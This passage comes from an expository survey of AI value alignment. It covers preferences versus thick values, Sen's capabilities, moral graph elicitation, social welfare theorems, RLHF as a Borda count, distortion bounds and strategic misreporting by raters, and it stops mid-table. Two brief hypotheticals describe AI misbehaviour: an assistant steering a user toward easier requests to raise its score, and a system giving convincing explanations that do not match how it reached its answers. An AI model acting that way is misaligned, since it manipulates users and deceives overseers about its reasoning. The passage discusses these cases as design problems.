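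In practice, engineers rarely use anything as refined as true preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The first figure is more reliable, because the two people who read each paper agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles, but only 75.1 per cent of the time on whether it defined them. The sample also leans towards preferences, since Smart and colleagues drew it from works that cite four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback.

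### Reasons, and options that resist ranking

A preference records that one option is better than another, but not why. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept for this reason. Thick concepts such as honesty, beauty or health combine description with evaluation. People use them to work out what they prefer, so preferences are products of reasons and values.

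A preference ranking omits the reasons behind it, and those reasons matter when a new option appears. A woman who always takes the train when she could fly may be afraid of flying, worried about the climate or fond of the view. If an airline introduces an electric plane, an assistant that has only her ranking can't determine whether to suggest it.

A defender of preferences can answer that a complete ranking would already include the electric plane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a list of comparisons between whole futures would be impossibly long and would give little guidance about anything not on it. Engineers instead use a utility function that gives weights to features such as emissions and scenery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this solves much of the problem, but some values are not features that a machine can observe directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance,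 the machine must estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it.

Their other objection is that a utility function has to place every pair of outcomes on one scale, and some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose she can't say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, U(stay) = U(move), then a gift of £100 on arrival would decide the matter, because

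U(move + £100) > U(move) = U(stay).

If she still cannot say which is better, the two were never equal, and no set of numbers represents her view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments showing that people have them. They suggest representing these gaps by modelling a decision in three stages. The person first judges the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

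Decision theorists have a classic argument that gaps are irrational. Suppose she has an offer to move with £100. She has no preference between that and staying, so she might swap it for staying. She also has no preference between staying and moving without the money, so she might swap again and end up £100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on recent work by other philosophers, reply that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up moving with £100, so she refuses to move without it. This seems to answer the argument, and she only has to remember what she has turned down.

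It is less clear what a machine should do when it reaches a gap. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that it must either apply a hidden weighting, which assumes the common measure that was missing, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which he says does not scale. For a decision like emigration, asking seems plainly right, and few people face one often enough for scale to matter. His point is strong for his own example of moderating online content, where free expression and users' safety often conflict and nobody can ask a person about every post.

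### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant follows standards that clients, tax authorities and other accountants can accept, rather than trying to satisfy all her client's preferences, which may include hiding income. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be an ideal of what a good assistant does. Different systems could follow different standards, so nobody would need to build one machine that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

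Roles also make incommensurable values easier to handle. People who could never rank freedom against security in general will accept a trade-off between speed and tolls in a route planner, so a utility function may do no harm within a narrow task.

Problems return when one assistant does many tasks. Suppose it can score up to 10 for summarising a document but only 6 for answering a tax question, and it tries to maximise its total for the day. It can then gain 4 points by persuading the user to request a summary instead of asking a tax question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of requests. It would still try to answer each request well, but it would have no reason to steer the user because it would have no preference about which requests came. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

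The main worry about negotiated standards is that they reflect the interests of whoever negotiated them. Employers and customers once agreed on what made a good servant, and servants had little say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualism, the view that rules are fair if each person affected could accept them, which would exclude many existing standards. But people will decide what someone could accept partly by asking what she wants, so preferences still serve as evidence. Some new roles, such as the artificial companion, also have no settled standard, and companies will have built habits around those roles before anyone negotiates one.

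### What a person is able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen offered a different measure of how well someone's life is going. In his terms, a person's functionings are the things she does and is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished, and her capabilities are the functionings within her reach. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

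Sen's strongest argument against relying on preferences is that people adjust them to their circumstances. A woman who has never had the chance to go to school may not want to, and a machine that satisfied her wants perfectly would then do little to improve her situation.

The two approaches also differ about options that a person doesn't take. Suppose a woman could teach, nurse or farm, and would choose to teach. On the simplest preference account, a set of options is worth as much to her as the best option in it:

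value of {teach, nurse, farm} = value of {teach}.

Removing the other two therefore does not make her worse off on Russell's account, whereas on Sen's she has lost something. Russell could reply that she may prefer to have a choice, and that a ranking of complete futures would include that preference. This reply works if she does prefer to have a choice, but Sen argues that people who have long gone without one may not.

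Alex John London and Hoda Heidari have applied the idea of capabilities to AI. Their account, as Edelman and colleagues summarise it, defines wellbeing by capabilities and functionings instead of preferences, and so distinguishes trivial help from help that advances a person's plans for her life. For example, reordering her usual takeaway would presumably be trivial, but helping her understand her tenancy agreement might not be. Wang and colleagues trained a drone-racing coach whose objective was how well the learner flew without it, which shows that part of this idea can work as an objective. An assistant with a similar goal would also guard against people becoming Russell's lotus eaters more directly than his three principles do.

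However, someone has to choose which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Both can say that they only want to put options within reach, and that people remain free to ignore them. That is a good answer for a school or a clinic, but a less satisfying one for an assistant that must decide whether to fill in a man's tax form or teach him to do it himself. If he has asked the assistant to fill it in and wants to save time, his preference looks like the better guide.

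### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues are concerned with what happens to a person's values as they pass through institutions. For example, someone opens an app because she wants meaningful connection with her friends. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company reports daily active users, advertisers buy impressions, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Everyone involved may do their job well, but none of these figures distinguishes an evening of good conversation from an evening of compulsive scrolling. Giving the recommendation system a more accurate model of what she wants would not be enough, because the company would still earn its money from the scrolling.

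They therefore want AI systems and institutions to share what they call thick models of value, structured accounts that record reasons and social meaning as well as rankings. They set three requirements:

- **Resistance to distortion.** The model should separate values such as love or responsibility from passing fads and addictions. It should also separate a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one that pressure or manipulation has produced.
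- **A place for shared values and norms.** An audience claps because clapping is how people show appreciation in a theatre. A model built only on individual payoffs has to invent a private reward for each person who claps.
- **Generalisation.** Reasons should carry over to new cases, so that people can apply their values, and renegotiate them, before the technology has moved on.

None of this determines which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say.

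They also argue against writing values as plain text, which is how AI companies now state much of what they want. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The word "helpful" fits all three. If the developers then add "but be safe", they cannot predict how the two phrases will interact, and the model may start refusing every medical question. Free text also lets in political slogans, which may express a considered position or only loyalty to a side. Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, makes a similar complaint about an early constitution for Claude, which asked for answers that support "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Two people can agree on the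 word "freedom" and mean different things by it.

This criticism applies better to short lists of principles than to the longer documents that companies have published since. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. The priority rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and the stated reasons in Anthropic's 2026 constitution make those documents slightly more like law. However, they still lack a way to verify that a model has interpreted them correctly.

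Thick models have problems too. Edelman and colleagues compare the three approaches and call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. The example they describe most fully is a survey method.

### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone looking for a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend wants one that is open and one that is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because only the second concerns something she cherishes. Their method, moral graph elicitation, collects such criteria and works out which ones people consider wiser:

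1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot. In the trial there were three: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January carried.
2. A language model, GPT-4, interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If he answers with a slogan, the interviewer asks what good thing lies behind it, when he has lived by it himself, or whom he admires for doing so.
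3. The interviewer turns his answers into a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. He can edit the card until it satisfies him.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.
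5. When a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second and label it with the kind of situation it applies to. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.
6. PageRank, the algorithm that Google devised to rank web pages, then scores the values. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly, so support passes along the chain.

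The cards are more specific than words like "honesty", which can become three different values: qualifying a claim to match the evidence, phrasing it so that the listener does not misunderstand, or saying what feels true even when it is hard. But a language model still has to interpret the short text on each card, so the method reduces the problem with plain text without removing it.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 people who represented the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements formed only one small cycle.

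In the trial's best-known result, 89 per cent of participants said that their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Each saw their value beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise. Edelman and colleagues report the result as agreement that both the process and the output were fair, which is broader than what participants were asked. The result is still encouraging, because participants had just seen another value judged wiser than their own. But it doesn't show that they approved of the other values in the graph, most of which the question did not show them, or that people outside the United States would agree. Nor does it show that anyone would like the behaviour of a chatbot trained on the graph, because Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet tested one. On a separate question, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented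 them well.

They also tested whether the method brings forward people with relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of them (22 per cent). As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. A method that recognises experience should produce this result, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

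The step that uses stories is probably the weakest. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judge whether it is one. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people and that they do not know by how much. A simple check would be to write an equally convincing story about the opposite change and see how many people accept it too.

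When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time, and cards written for the other two questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost anything, which would count against the claim that they give detailed guidance. The researchers had also selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which may have narrowed the gap between the two rates. All these results come from the method's inventors, in a trial that OpenAI funded, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*.

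### Who decides what counts as a value?

A thick model needs a rule for what to leave out, and the comparison with grammar makes such rules seem more neutral than they are. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of a mere means to an end, but a man who grew up poor might disagree. In the interviews about abortion, some people who began by citing the Bible against it went on to speak of trusted mentors and of the girl's own faith and conscience. Some may have found this a truer account of what they cared about. But a believer could also hold that obedience to scripture is the value and that mentors are only a means to it, and the interviewer's questions steer people away from that answer.

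The trial provides some evidence that participants did not feel pushed. Those whose first messages were more ideological were no less likely to say afterwards that their values expressed what they cared about. This is reassuring, but a language model judged how ideological the messages were, and people who have just spent 15 minutes writing a card with a patient interviewer may be inclined to like the card.

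Whether such filtering is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides someone for her own good, depends on what the machine does next. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the machine could leave the decision with her by asking whether she means energy and enjoyment or better blood tests, or it could override her by dismissing the request as a fad. A thick model could support either response. Its defenders can fairly add that leaving wants unfiltered also does harm, since the gambler then gets his next bet. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues also depends on a filter, because it counts only what the reflective self gains.

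Edelman and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can ask about preferences without some theory of value. To learn whether a man values integrity, a researcher has to know which questions would reveal it, such as whether he tells the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keeps a promise under pressure. This seems right, so the practical issue is whether people can see and change the theory being used. A moral graph does fairly well here, because anyone can look up a card and trace it to the interviews it came from. The definition of a value is harder for participants to change, because three researchers chose it before the first interview.

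Smart and colleagues raise a different doubt about all these methods. They draw on anthropology to argue that values take their meaning from the communities and situations in which people act on them. Yet 91 per cent of the papers they read did not refer to any specific group whose values a machine should follow. The moral graph trial does name its population, but if values belong to a community's shared practices, private interviews with 500 strangers seem poorly suited to finding them. Smart and colleagues outline psychological and anthropological theories that could help, but they give no procedure for training a machine on them. They also report that only 3 per cent of the papers treated values in a thick way. That figure is unreliable because pairs of readers agreed on the distinction just 52.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that thick values may be hard to recognise.

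### Values for situations that nobody foresaw

Spizzirri argues that any fixed account of what people value, even a good one, will fail as machines become more capable, whether it is a utility function, a constitution or a set of learned preferences. He combines three problems. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, a point he takes from David Hume. Values conflict and have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued. And capable machines change the world that the account was written for.

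His examples of the third problem are the most original part of the argument. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original training did not separate the two because nobody had needed the distinction. Or suppose an assistant must get consent before doing anything important. Over the years its user grows so attached to it that she approves things she would once have refused. Her approval still meets the original definition of consent, but perhaps lacks what made consent matter.

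Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine each other. Researchers can collect more data to get closer to what people really value, but if values conflict, so will the data. They can keep several objectives separate, but the objectives may change meaning while the system runs. He claims to show only that the known fixed accounts fail together, not that no fixed account could work.

Parts of Spizzirri's argument are too strong. Philosophers still dispute Berlin's view, so Spizzirri cannot simply use it to show that a utility function is a false picture of human values. He also doubts that retraining would help, because people would express their new preferences in old concepts, yet he explains both kinds of transparency in ordinary English. People do notice when a word has taken on two meanings, and new training data can reflect that if someone collects it.

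His conclusion allows for this, because he blames the trap on closure, when people stop revising a specification in light of its effects. By that test, the proposals differ more in how they stay open to revision than in what they aim at. An assistance game assumes that the answer is a utility function, but the machine keeps revising its estimate of that function until it grows confident. A company can revise a constitution whenever it likes. A moral graph is a snapshot, but new interviews could add cards and arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues also hope that a very capable AI could one day propose arrows for people to check. Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often good enough for limited tools that people monitor.

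His own example of consent shows a drawback of openness. The people who revise a machine's values will have been living with it, and it may have changed them. In a moral graph, a change of values counts as an improvement when most participants judge it wiser, but a persuasive enough machine could influence that judgement too.

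## How are the wants of many people combined?

A machine that controls one household's heating has to serve several people, and one that sets bus timetables has to serve thousands. These people want different things, so in addition to information about what each person wants, the machine needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines the wellbeing of many people into one score for each outcome.

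Suppose a council can build either a road or a clinic. The road would give Ann a utility of 9 and Bob 2, while the clinic would give each of them 5. Adding the utilities favours the road, by 11 to 10. Multiplying them favours the clinic, by 25 to 18, and so does judging each outcome by whoever is worse off, by 5 to 2. All three rules have serious defenders, and learning more about what Ann and Bob want would not settle which one to use.

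### Harsanyi's theorem and Arrow's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a society must add utilities if it meets three conditions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the consistency axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a utility function represents them.
- Society's preferences, or those of a machine acting for it, satisfy the same axioms.
- If some people prefer one lottery to another and nobody prefers the reverse, society prefers it too. If nobody prefers either, neither does society.

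The social score is then a weighted sum, W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight above zero.

An example shows why the worse-off rule breaks these conditions. Ann and Bob both need the only available kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and leaves the other with 0. A coin toss gives each an expected score of 0.5. The alternative is a drug worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer the toss. But one of them ends up with 0 however the coin lands, so a machine that maximises the expected score of the worse-off person chooses the drug, against the wishes of both. Adding the scores avoids this mistake. However, with equal weights, the toss totals 1, the same as giving the kidney to Ann without a toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, so a society may reasonably reject the second condition.

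The theorem also assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a result by Andrew Critch for people who disagree about them. If they want a plan such that no other plan looks better to all of them, the machine must gradually give more weight to those whose predictions come true.

Kenneth Arrow had reached a bleaker result in 1951. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and asked four things of it:

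- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its own ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose three neighbours are deciding what to do with a vacant plot. Ann's order of preference is garden, playground, car park. Bob's is playground, car park, garden, and Carol's is car park, garden, playground. Two of the three prefer the garden to the playground, two prefer the playground to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the garden, so each option loses a majority vote to one of the others.

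The two theorems are compatible because they assume different information about people. Arrow's rule receives only rankings. Suppose we also know how strongly the neighbours feel, on a common scale:

| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 12 | 4 | 5 |

The circle disappears and the garden comes first, but this depends on the common scale. Amartya Sen later proved that Arrow's result still holds when each person has a utility function but nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply that comparison, because it proves that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that any coherent social welfare function needs collective judgements about which values to pursue, and will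 therefore conflict with some people's values.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by ten, they predict the same choices, but she counts ten times as much in the sum. So we can't determine her weight from her behaviour.

One common solution is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. This treats someone who could lose her home like someone who could lose a parking space. But if the scales have no limits, one individual's wants could outweigh everyone else's. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets far more satisfaction from everything than other people do. A machine adding up utilities would give it everything.

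Sen argued that rough comparisons are often enough. People can judge without an exact scale that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. In the neighbours' case, the garden still ranks first unless Ann's numbers overstate her feelings more than threefold. A machine could therefore calculate how wrong its comparisons would have to be to change its decision, and ask people when the margin is small.

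### Malice, envy and rank

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists some wants that cause trouble even when comparison between people is possible, starting with the wish to harm others. Suppose three neighbours dislike Bob, and each loses half a unit of utility for every unit of wellbeing he gains. Each unit Bob gains then changes the sum of everyone's utility by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so a machine that maximised the sum would make him worse off. Harsanyi excluded sadism, malice, envy and resentment from the sum because he held that morality rests on goodwill between people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell thinks that machine designers could cautiously ignore malice too.

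Envy is harder. If Ann loses e units for every unit by which Bob is ahead of her, and a and b are their levels of wellbeing, her utility is

a − e(b − a) = (1 + e)a − eb.

If Ann envies Bob, his wellbeing counts against him just as it does under malice, although she wishes him no harm and would be equally content if she caught up. A machine that ignored her envy would ignore something that makes her unhappy. It would also have to decide what to do about pride, which enters the calculation in the same way and supports many people's self-respect.

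Positional goods are goods that people value for the rank they confer. A place at the most sought-after school is one, because a child can get in only if another does not. If every family has an assistant that improves its application, each assistant serves its own family well, but the same number of children get in as before. A machine working for all the families would detect that the effort was wasted, but one working for a single family would not.

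### The market's weights

Markets already combine the wants of many people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set out the conditions under which trading leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The conditions are that people can make every possible trade, including trades over effects on third parties, and that nobody has market power or private information. The resulting outcome maximises a social welfare function in which people's weights depend on what they owned at the start.

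Suppose a clinic sells its last treatment slot to the highest bidder. A man with an income of 100,000 bids 100, and a woman with an income of 5,000 bids 20. Each has bid the most that the treatment is worth to them. If utility is the natural logarithm of income, their gains from treatment are

ln(100,000) − ln(99,900) ≈ 0.001 for him, and

ln(5,000) − ln(4,980) ≈ 0.004 for her.

Under pricing, the slot goes to the man, who gains a quarter as much as she does. With this utility function, a bid is roughly the bidder's gain multiplied by their income, so each person's gain is weighted by their income. To outbid him, she would have to gain about twenty times as much as he does.

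The comparison assumes that the same logarithmic function relates income to welfare for both people, so losing 1 per cent of income hurts them equally. An economist who refuses to compare welfare between people would say only that one person was willing to pay more than the other.

Many economists who accept the comparison would still leave the price alone and change the incomes, and they have a good argument. Suppose the clinic gives the woman the slot and lets her sell it to the man for 60. Both prefer this to her keeping the slot, and the money raises her utility by about 0.012, three times as much as the treatment would have. This reply rests on the second welfare theorem, which holds that perfect markets can reach any final distribution a society chooses, given the right starting allocation. If the two patients had 52,500 each, he would bid about 53 and she would bid about 210 for the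 same gains as before, so the slot would go to her, the patient who gains more from it.

The theorem requires transfers that do not alter people's behaviour. Taxes on actual earnings discourage some people from earning, so a government would have to base the transfers on something like inborn earning power, which it cannot observe. The theorem also requires perfect markets, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that most work in economics is about how real markets fall short. Until somebody carries out the redistribution, a machine that allocates treatment by price favours the smaller gain, even if a better distribution of income is possible in theory.

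### Pooled ratings as an election

Developers who train a language model on human ratings also combine many people's wants, usually without choosing a rule for it. They pool the comparisons from all raters and fit one reward model to them, without giving it the raters' identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win against the others.

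Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80 per cent of users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. These users lose 1 unit each from seeing the information, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 each. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But only 20 per cent of comparisons favour answers that mention it, so training on them teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

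The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B gets the higher score. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each rival, while B wins 40 per cent against A and all of them against C, an average of 70 per cent. If C were removed, A would score higher than B, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's third condition. B may still be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

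Pooled training ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can do this in every case from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has. They also warn that giving extreme preferences full weight, which would help the poorer students, could be dangerous when those preferences are harmful.

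Their remedy is for the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree. They tested this on ratings that mixed two questions, which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. When prompts were designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25 per cent of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 per cent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. As a general rule for combining people's wants, though, judging by the low end gives the most influence to whoever dislikes an answer most.

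### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be. They assume that each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that she prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the answer she likes better. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

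D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Suppose raters choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 per cent of the time. Then β is ln 99, or about 4.6, and D is about 2.34. Now suppose 18.7 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The larger group's mild dislike of A offsets the smaller group's strong liking, so every comparison splits evenly. However many comparisons are collected, they cannot distinguish A from the other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.187 and theirs is 0.081.

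Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. For the three neighbours, it would choose each use of the plot with probability one third. Standard training on ratings does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove only that its distortion is at most D² when training can change the model without limit. The table converts these bounds into the share of the best average utility that each method guarantees.

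| Raters choose their least favourite over their favourite | Nash learning | Standard training, no limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 73% | 53% |
| 1% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| 0.1% of the time | 29% | 8% |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their errors carry information about how strongly they prefer an answer. A rater who occasionally errs does so more often when she hardly cares which answer is chosen. A rater who never errs picks her preferred answer whether she likes it slightly more or far more, so her choices don't show the strength of her preference.

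In practice, developers keep the model close to an earlier version. Nash learning retains its guarantee under this constraint, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if some pairs of answers are compared disproportionately often. These are worst cases built from unusual populations, and they do not measure how much welfare is lost with today's chatbots. Gölz and colleagues also acknowledge that high average welfare does not protect minorities.

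A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound D to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning left at least one group worse off than random choice would have. They chose the groups after looking at part of the data, which may make the method look better than it is. The method also cannot help with something people must share, such as the neighbours' plot.

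All of this assumes the ratings are real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many are not, because people asked about something they have never considered often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

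### Reasons to misreport

A person in an ordinary assistance game has no reason to mislead the machine, because both receive the same payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves N people, each with a private reward function. The machine maximises a social welfare function of their rewards, such as the sum or the minimum, while each person cares only about her own reward.

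Suppose two flatmates want the heating at 20 and 24 degrees, and a machine sets it to the average of their requests. Honest requests give 22. If the first flatmate asks for 16 instead, she gets the 20 she wants. The second then has a reason to ask for 28, and the machine ends up with wrong information about what both want. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this problem is general. If people can have any preferences, and what they show the machine matters to them only through its effect on the machine, then a fixed rule can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. Rules that involve chance add only mixtures of similar kinds of rules.

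Raters can do the same under pooled training. In the example with answers A, B and C, the 60 per cent who like A best could claim to like B least. B's average would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, and A would win.

A second 2020 paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proposes that machines learn from actions whose results people have to live with. For example, someone who cooks a dish she dislikes to mislead a kitchen robot still has to eat it. In a vote among three options by three people, a voter could gain from dishonesty for a third of the possible preferences. When her own demonstration mattered to her as much as the outcome, this fell to a ninth. But the more often the machine acts afterwards, the more a person can gain by misleading it, and the less one bad dinner matters in comparison. The protection is therefore weakest for the machines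 with the most influence. It doesn't apply to people who rate answers to other users' questions, because they don't have to live with the answers.

Another approach takes the median. If a third flatmate wants 22 degrees, the median of the three requests is 22, and the one who wants 20 cannot lower it by asking for 16. This works because each flatmate has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply a median to the rewards they infer from each rater. Honesty is then approximately each rater's best strategy, provided that the system can vary each feature of its behaviour independently. Without such assumptions, designers must choose between methods that raters can manipulate and methods that may serve raters badly. The researchers prove that one dishonest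 rater can ruin the result of an existing method, and that with k raters, any method that makes honesty always best achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare.

Developers could also pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can work even when nobody knows the right answer. In other schemes, people pay for the effect their reports have on everyone else, which makes exaggeration expensive. But a payment of 100 is a smaller sacrifice for someone who earns 100,000 than for someone who earns 5,000. Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when wealth is unequal. A scheme that charges people for influence therefore gives more weight to the wants of richer people, as markets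 do.

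## Is an economy a machine with the wrong objective?

Companies and markets were combining people's wants long before anyone trained a language model on ratings, and some computer scientists think they have already gone wrong in the way Russell fears machines will. In *Emergences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) thinks corporations and nation states have already become very powerful and developed goals that differ from ours, as people worry AI will. People set up a corporation to serve them, but it does not exactly serve its founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and none of these groups controls it.

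His reason is Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics under which a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. No chief executive can match the variety of a company with 100,000 employees. This seems to prove less than Hillis wants, because a driver controls where her car goes without matching every state of its engine, and a shareholder who cares only about dividends may need little more control than that. Hillis is more convincing about software. An employee could once ignore a company rule that made no sense for a particular customer. Now the rule is often part of the software, so he cannot solve the customer's problem even if he wants to.

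The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected in the same discussion that industrialisation had already produced these huge organisations, and people on average had become healthier and had fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle why a corporation's goals must conflict with ours. Hillis answered that it depends on the balance of power, and that recent technology has strengthened large corporations more than the individuals who might influence them. Gopnik's evidence is good against the claim that corporations must make people worse off, but it doesn't show that the harms they do were necessary for those gains.

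### When trading serves people, and when it fails

Economists can state exactly when, in theory, trading serves people well. In the perfect markets of the last section, people can make every trade at no cost, and nobody has market power or private information. Once trading stops in such markets, one person can gain only at another's expense. This result is the first welfare theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat as a result about alignment. It holds, roughly, because people make any trade that benefits both sides, so trading stops only when no such trades remain.

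Each condition matters. If a town's only pharmacy charges 30 for a medicine that costs it 10, a customer who would have paid 20 goes without, although a sale at 15 would have benefited both. If the owner of a sound used car cannot prove that it is sound, buyers offer less than it is worth to her, so she keeps it. Externalities are the most important failures for the comparison with machines. They are costs or benefits that fall on someone outside a transaction and are missing from its price.

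A hypothetical dye works sits upstream of a fishery. The first tonne of dye adds nearly 10 to the works' profit and each further tonne adds less, so profit from q tonnes is 10q − q²/2. Every tonne also costs the fishery 4 in dead fish.

| Tonnes of dye | Profit of the works | Loss to the fishery | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

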